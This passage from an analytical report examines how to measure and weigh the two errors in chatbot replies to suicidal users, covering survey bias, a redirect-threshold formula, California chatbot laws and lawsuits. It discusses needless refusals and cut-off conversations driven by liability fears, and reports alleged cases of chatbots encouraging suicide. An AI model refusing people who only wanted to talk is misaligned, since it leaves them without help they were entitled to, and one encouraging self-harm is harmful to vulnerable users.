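| People find their use embarrassing | Hides both help and harm |

Differences in who chooses to respond could alone produce a satisfaction rate as high as the one Ajmani and colleagues found. Suppose 1,000 people have used AI in a crisis and half are satisfied. If 8% of the satisfied people and 2% of the others answer a survey, the sample will contain 40 satisfied people and 10 dissatisfied ones, for a satisfaction rate of 80% instead of 50%. Asking people about their most memorable experience could distort the result further, in either direction.

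Ueda and colleagues reduced this problem by inviting people to a survey about seeking help for mental health, without mentioning AI, so chatbot enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. The respondents still came from a commercial panel of people who choose to answer online surveys, so the results may not hold for the whole country.

Surveys can also miss people who stop using an app. Maples and colleagues accepted only students who had used Replika for more than a month. A student who disclosed suicidal thoughts in the first week, got an unhelpful reply and deleted the app could not take part. The rule also excluded anyone who felt better after two weeks and no longer needed Replika. Refusals were common among the users Tang and colleagues surveyed, so a survey limited to long-term users could miss many refusals.

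The people who drop out of a study aren't always the unhappiest. In the Character.AI panel, people with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return, with the odds falling by about 27% for each additional standard deviation. People who used the chatbots more intensively were also less likely to return. Most of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants had become inactive on the recruitment website, rather than because they refused the second survey. Zhang and colleagues used the first survey to estimate who was likely to return and adjusted their results accordingly, but this cannot correct for differences they did not measure, such as a crisis during the intervening year.

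Many users, like callers to crisis lines, would have felt better soon anyway, so they also give chatbots credit for improvement that the chatbots didn't cause. If 70 of 100 users would have felt better by morning without help and a chatbot helps five more, all 75 can honestly say that they talked to a chatbot and then improved. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved about 40% as much as users did, so roughly that share of the users' improvement would probably have come without the chatbot.

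Exaggerated accounts of being rescued make supportive conversations look more helpful than they are, while the absence of people who left makes refusals look less harmful. A survey with both errors could lead a developer to favor either policy, and collecting more answers in the same way would not remove the errors.

### Improving the surveys

In a **probability sample**, researchers choose people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses, instead of waiting for volunteers. McBain and colleagues used panels recruited this way, so their respondents included young people with no strong opinion about AI. Some bias remains because only 49.8% of those contacted in early 2025 responded.

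Crises are also too rare for surveys of ordinary size. If we assume that 1% of adults told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in the past year, a survey of 1,000 would find about ten of them, and finding 400 would take 40,000 respondents. Adding a few questions to a large national health survey would be cheaper than running a new one. Those questions should cover whether the chatbot refused or redirected the person, and whether anything it wrote made matters worse.

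Someone recalling a crisis months later knows how it ended, which can change how they remember the conversation. Zhang and colleagues recommend questioning people repeatedly in daily life, a method called ecological momentary assessment. A researcher could ask an hour after a conversation how distressed the person is, and the next day whether they have contacted anyone. In the ResourceBot study, participants received the follow-up questions after an hour.

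Researchers should send the questions by text message or email to people who agreed in advance, because a pop-up inside the chatbot would miss anyone who closed it after a refusal. People give better reports of events and feelings when asked soon afterward, but they still can't know what would have happened without the chatbot.

**Asking about other people.** In the network scale-up method, researchers ask respondents how many people they know, and how many of those people have had a certain experience. This can capture people who would never answer the survey themselves, including those who have died. The estimated share of the population is

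share = total number of cases reported / total number of people known

If 10,000 respondents each know 300 people and report 600 cases between them, the estimate is 600 / 3,000,000, or 0.02%.

The method works only if people know about their acquaintances' experiences. In the November survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Suppose each of the others knew 300 people and told one of them. An acquaintance of someone who had sought advice would then have about a 1 in 800 chance of knowing about it, and the method would miss nearly every case. Researchers can correct for this by dividing their estimate by the chance of knowing, but when that chance is so small, a slight error in it would greatly change the result.

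Deaths are easier to count this way because relatives usually know about them. But relatives may not know that a chatbot was involved. For example, Sophie Rottenberg's family found out only because a friend looked through her laptop. The method could give a rough minimum for deaths that families link to chatbots. It couldn't show whether the chatbots caused them, and it would reveal almost nothing about deaths that conversations prevented.

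**Linking answers to logs.** With users' permission, researchers could compare what people say with what the chatbot wrote. Ajmani and colleagues did not ask for transcripts, to protect respondents' privacy, so they could not check how often the frustrated respondent's chatbot recommended a helpline or whether it also offered anything else. Researchers could check both in a developer's logs. They could also see who stopped using the product right after a refusal, then try harder to reach those people or give more weight to the answers of the few who respond.

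Yuan and colleagues found more language about loneliness and suicide in the Reddit posts of Replika users, and also interviewed active users. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the interviewees often described the chatbot as a place to open up and rehearse difficult conversations. The study doesn't show that any one person felt comforted while getting worse, because the analysis of posts covered nearly 2,000 people and the interviews only 18. Linking posts and interviews from the same people could show whether this happens.

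The privacy risks are serious. Ajmani and colleagues point out that someone could lose a job if a record of their suicidal crisis leaked, and that suicide-related acts are illegal in some countries. They want developers to keep as little of this data as possible and let users delete it, which would limit how many answers researchers could link.

**Testing people's guesses.** Better samples and linked logs would still not show what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can make that question easier to answer by asking about smaller, concrete facts that bear on it, such as "Who else could you have reached that night?" and "What were you about to do when you opened the chat?" People can answer these without judging whether they would have died.

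Researchers could also test how accurately users guess what they would have done without a supportive conversation by asking them in a randomized trial. Suppose 30% of people assigned to supportive conversations say they would otherwise have harmed themselves, but only 3% of those assigned to a hotline card do so. Because the groups were assigned at random, about 3% of the first group would have harmed themselves with the card alone. If people were comparing the conversation with the card, at least nine in ten of those who said they would have harmed themselves would be wrong. Researchers who survey similar users without a control group could reduce their count of reported rescues by the same proportion.

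## Weighing the two kinds of error

No detector perfectly separates people at risk from everyone else, so even a developer that knew exactly how redirects affect people would still have to decide whom to redirect. The chatbot can carry on an ordinary conversation with someone who needed urgent human help, or it can cut off someone who only wanted to talk. Reducing one error usually increases the other.

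### When a redirect pays

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is at risk. Let *B* be the average benefit of a redirect to someone at risk, compared with carrying on the conversation. Let *C* be its average cost to someone who is not at risk, including the lost conversation and the hurt of rejection. Redirecting does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

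Suppose 0.15% of a million users are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 others. Because people at risk are so rare, they make up only 11.9% of those flagged.

| Illustrative result, in units of *C* | *B* is 20 times *C* | *B* is 5 times *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting pays if *p* is above | 4.8% | 16.7% |
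| Benefit to 1,350 people at risk | 27,000 | 6,750 |
| Cost to 9,985 others | 9,985 | 9,985 |
| Net effect of redirecting everyone flagged | +17,015 | −3,235 |

Redirecting breaks even when *B* is about 7.4 times *C*. A better detector would lower that ratio. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the people not at risk instead of 1%, 57% of the flagged people would be at risk, and redirecting would be the better choice even if *B* and *C* were equal.

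All this assumes that redirects help people at risk, which nobody has shown. Suppose redirecting 100 people at risk leads two more of them to reach a counselor, and each of those two gains 10 units of well-being. If the other 98 each lose half a unit because the chatbot stopped talking to them, the total is 20 − 49 = −29, and *B* is negative. Redirecting then harms both groups, so even a perfect detector would not make it beneficial.

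The threshold formula also fails if *B* is negative. If *B* is −3 times *C*, for example, the threshold is −50%. Every probability is above that, so a developer who applied the formula carelessly would redirect everyone, when the right answer is to redirect no one. Developers therefore have to establish that *B* is positive before using the formula.

### Replies between the two extremes

A chatbot can often avoid the choice by matching its reply to how urgent the situation is. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chats, describes how in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025). The chatbot would first judge whether the person is planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go. In an acute crisis, it would offer to connect the person with 988 and suggest ways to lower their stress while they are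 on the line. It would steer the person toward other people more firmly as their distress increased.

Suppose, for illustration, that this graded reply keeps 90% of a redirect's benefit to people at risk and does a fifth as much harm to everyone else. Its net effect is +22,303 if *B* is 20 times *C*, and +4,078 if *B* is 5 times *C*. Both results are better than the redirect's. With *B* at 20 times *C*, the graded reply would still be better if it kept only about 71% of the benefit.

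Asking about suicide also works as a second test. Suppose half of the flagged people who are at risk say yes, as do 2% of those who aren't. About 77% of those who say yes are at risk, so redirecting them is worthwhile even if *B* is only 5 times *C*. Among those who say no, 6.5% are still at risk, because many people hide suicidal thoughts. That is above the 4.8% threshold that applies when *B* is 20 times *C*, so in that case the chatbot should stay alert to risk even after a denial.

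### Who bears each error

If a chatbot fails someone who needed emergency help, that person and their family suffer most, but a lawsuit can make the developer bear some of the loss. Someone who is needlessly redirected to a hotline loses an evening's conversation and has little basis for a lawsuit.

False alarms also burden crisis lines. If the detector in the example screened 900 million users a week, it would wrongly flag about 9 million. If a fifth of those people were in the United States and 2% of that group contacted 988, the line would get about 36,000 extra contacts a week, more than a fifth of its current volume. Counselors would have less time for callers at risk, which would also reduce *B*.

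California's main law on crisis replies, SB 243, addresses only the missed cases. Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots in the state must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must show a notice that refers them to a crisis line. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines companion chatbots by their capabilities, such as sustaining a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect that the same definition, used in a later statute, will cover some general-purpose chatbots.

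A chatbot that gives a referral and continues a supportive conversation complies with SB 243, which does not require it to stop talking. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but a needless redirect does not violate the law.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis notices they issued and describe their protocols, including any that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". That wording may lead some companies to see silence about suicide as the safe choice. The count will be of little use for measuring either error, because the company in the example would report 11,335 notices whether its redirects prevented or caused deaths.

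A second California statute, Adam's Law, named for Adam Raine, adds duties toward children, most of them starting in July 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives companies a choice when a threat is credible and imminent. They can alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a quick connection to a crisis line.

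Other parts of Adam's Law could make supportive conversations rarer. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, a session must end after an hour, with no listed exception for a child in crisis. In certain cases, companies must also keep records, for at least three years, of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. This will preserve more evidence of harm, but there will be no comparable record of the harm that conversations prevented.

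A third proposal, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), would have made redirects compulsory. The chatbot would give a warning and the 988 number the first time a user credibly expressed an intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The bill's supporters want to interrupt rumination and direct people to trained professionals. The bill reached the state Senate in May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

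Waiting for a second statement would reduce false alarms. If the detector's errors were independent, requiring two flags would identify 1,215 people at risk and only about 100 others. But errors tend to repeat, since someone who jokes darkly once will probably do so again. People at risk would also learn from the warning that another honest statement would end the conversation, and some would keep quiet.

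### Lawsuits and what they have to prove

The committee's analysis lists 11 cases from 2023 to 2025 in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged or contributed to suicide or self-harm. None of the complaints is that a chatbot did harm by turning someone away.

Several of these cases have led to lawsuits. The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, settled in January 2026. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025, and other plaintiffs sued that year over the deaths of four more ChatGPT users. A suit against Google over the death of a Gemini user followed in March 2026. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports another, filed by a Canadian mother in June. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which brings such cases, announced three more against OpenAI, one over the death of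 a 15-year-old. Because the Setzer case settled without a verdict on whether the chatbot caused his death, it gives developers little guidance on which replies a jury would accept.

Courts also ask what would have happened otherwise. In an American negligence case over a death, the family usually has to show that the person would probably not have died without the defendant's conduct. California juries decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and it generally doesn't count as one if the same harm would have occurred anyway. A family can therefore lose if their relative would have died either way, however badly the chatbot behaved. Courts make exceptions for some cases in which each of two causes would have been enough on its own.

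This standard makes harm from redirects almost impossible to prove. Suppose a redirect policy raises the risk of a suicide attempt from 3.0% to 3.3%, which means 300 extra attempts among 100,000 people. If the policy prevents no attempts, it causes only one in 11 of those that occur, so no single family could show that the redirect was probably to blame. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages suicide is far stronger evidence.

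### Would less liability help?

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that this pressure produces worse replies. Companies can't prevent every suicide, so if they are liable for any conversation later linked to one, their chatbots will refer users to 988 at the first sign of distress or end the conversation. Companies will also invest less in detecting and responding to risk, because any attempt to help could lead to a lawsuit. Miers and Yeh suggest a liability shield similar to Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post.

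Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* explains that before Section 230, a court held that a service that moderated users' posts could face more liability than one that did nothing, which gave companies a reason not to moderate. A similar liability shield for chatbots would remove the penalty for trying to help.

Supporters of liability point to the companies' commercial motives. Frances accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of almost everything else and argues that a safer product would be less attractive to users and less profitable. He sees lawsuits as one of the few pressures that might change the company's behavior. A commenter on the Techdirt article argues that if a physical product sometimes persuaded people to kill themselves, its maker would be sued, however useful others found it. Families also have a claim to redress whether or not lawsuits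 improve later chatbots.

The threshold formula can express both arguments. Let *a* be the share of the loss that a developer bears when it fails to redirect someone at risk, and *b* the share it bears when it redirects someone needlessly. A developer that considers only its own losses will redirect if

p > bC / (aB + bC)

If *a* and *b* are equal, this is the same threshold as before. Now suppose that lawsuits make the developer bear half the loss from missed cases but only 1% of the loss from needless redirects. With *B* at 5 times *C*, the developer will redirect anyone whose probability of being at risk is above 0.4%, although the right threshold is 16.7%. Miers and Yeh fear this outcome. But if a shield reduces *a* to zero, the threshold becomes 100%, and the developer never redirects anyone as long as doing so loses it any business. A shield would therefore replace too many redirects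 with too few, although in practice bad publicity and the developer's own conscience would keep *a* above zero.

Miers and Yeh also overstate the reach of SB 243, which creates liability for injuries that result from breaking its rules, not for every conversation that precedes a death. The law does leave other legal claims in place. Their prediction about chatbots' behavior has only partly come true. Nepal and colleagues tested chatbots in September 2026, after a year of lawsuits, and found that they nearly always began with a referral. But many kept talking, and newer versions dropped the referral sooner. OpenAI's 2025 announcement that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with minors fits the prediction better.

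A conditional shield would be more promising than a general one. Kaveladze and colleagues would protect developers that follow agreed design guidelines, leaving others open to lawsuits. The guidelines would have to address needless redirects as well as missed cases, or they would repeat the error of rubrics that penalize only missed referrals. Companies may also try to shape such rules in their favor. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to get state chatbot rules written to exempt some of their main products.

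Another option is to separate compensation from blame. The United States has a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to show that the manufacturer was at fault. A similar fund could compensate families without giving companies a reason to avoid difficult conversations. But the vaccine fund relies on research into which injuries vaccines cause, and there is no comparable research on chatbots.

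### Do caused and prevented deaths count equally?

So far, the calculations have treated a death that a chatbot causes and a death that it fails to prevent as equally bad. One argument for this is that the person who dies loses the same thing either way. In 1975, the philosopher James Rachels compared two cases. One man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, finds the child already drowning, and stands by. The second man seems no better than the first, which suggests that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

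Another argument is based on what people would choose for themselves. In the earlier illustrative trial of 100,000 people, the risk of a suicide attempt was 3.0% under a redirect policy and 2.5% under a support policy. Someone who knew nothing else about themselves would choose support, even if it harmed some people who would otherwise have been safe. The argument is weaker for people who know more about themselves. In one version of the example, support doubled the risk for people who live with their families, so they would have reason to object.

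Many philosophers think the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. Philippa Foot's example is a driver on the way to save five people. The driver may pass by one person who also needs rescue, but may not run over someone trapped on the road in order to reach the five in time. In both cases one person dies and five are saved, yet only running someone over seems wrong. On this view, a company can't justify letting its chatbot talk some people into suicide on the grounds that it talks more people out of it.

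If a caused harm counts for more than a prevented one, the net effect is no longer enough to choose a policy. The three populations below all fit the trial's result:

| Illustrative number per 100,000 | Fewest saved | In between | Most saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by support | 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Harmed by support | 0 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Balance if both count equally | +500 | +500 | +500 |
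| Balance if a caused harm counts double | +500 | −500 | −2,000 |

Anyone who gives extra weight to causing harm needs to know how many people are harmed by supportive conversations, and even a perfect trial may not reveal that number.

It is also unclear whether a refusal does harm or only fails to help. A refusal mostly leaves people where they would be without chatbots, so it looks like a failure to help. But the developer built a product that invites people to confide in it, and wrote or trained the rule that cuts them off. Someone who starts to rescue a swimmer and then lets go has done more than fail to help, especially if other rescuers have turned back. Similarly, under American law, strangers generally have no duty to rescue, but those who take charge of a helpless person must not leave them worse off. Redirecting someone after months of intimate conversation is more like letting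 go of the swimmer than refusing someone's first message is.

The stricter duty therefore supports a firm rule that a chatbot must never encourage suicide or give information that someone could use for it, whatever the average outcomes are. It does not favor redirects over supportive conversations, because each can both cause harm and fail to prevent it. Counting harms caused and harms not prevented equally is the more defensible rule for that choice.

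### Which unknown would change the decision

A measurement is valuable to a developer if it could change what the developer does. Suppose the developer's best guess is that *B* is 10 times *C*. Redirecting everyone flagged then has a net benefit of 3,515 units of *C* per million users. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, to reverse that conclusion.

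| Unknown | Assumed value | Redirecting stops paying if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users at risk | 0.15% | Below 0.11% |
| Share of people at risk whom the detector catches | 90% | Below 67% |
| Share of other people whom it wrongly flags | 1% | Above 1.35% |
| Benefit to someone at risk | 10 times *C* | Below 7.4 times *C* |

All four are close enough to matter. A developer could narrow down the first three by having clinicians review samples of its conversations, but nobody knows even whether *B* is positive or negative.

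We can estimate the value of learning *B* before deciding whether to redirect. Suppose *B* is equally likely to be −5, 5 or 20 times *C*. For every million users, redirecting everyone flagged would then have a net effect of −16,735, −3,235 or +17,015 times *C*. The average is −985, so a developer that had to decide now should not redirect. A developer that learned *B* first would redirect only in the third case, gaining 17,015 a third of the time, or about 5,700 on average. Learning *B* is therefore worth as much, for every million users, as sparing about 5,700 people a needless redirect.

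By comparison, suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that its detector wrongly flags 0.5% or 1.5% of people who are not at risk. Learning which rate is true would be worth about 2,000 units, roughly a third as much, though it would take far less work than a trial.

A study that raised the estimate of *B* from 20 to 30 times *C* would not change the decision, and neither would SB 243's counts of crisis notices. The independent audits that Adam's Law requires of large companies from 2029 could be more useful, because they must document how the company tested whether its safety measures work.

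The graded reply also changes which unknown matters most. If it keeps 90% of a redirect's benefit and does a fifth of the harm, it is the better choice whether *B* is 5 or 20 times *C*, so a more precise estimate within that range would not change the decision. The developer would instead need to know how much of the benefit the graded reply keeps, which it can learn only by comparing the two replies directly.
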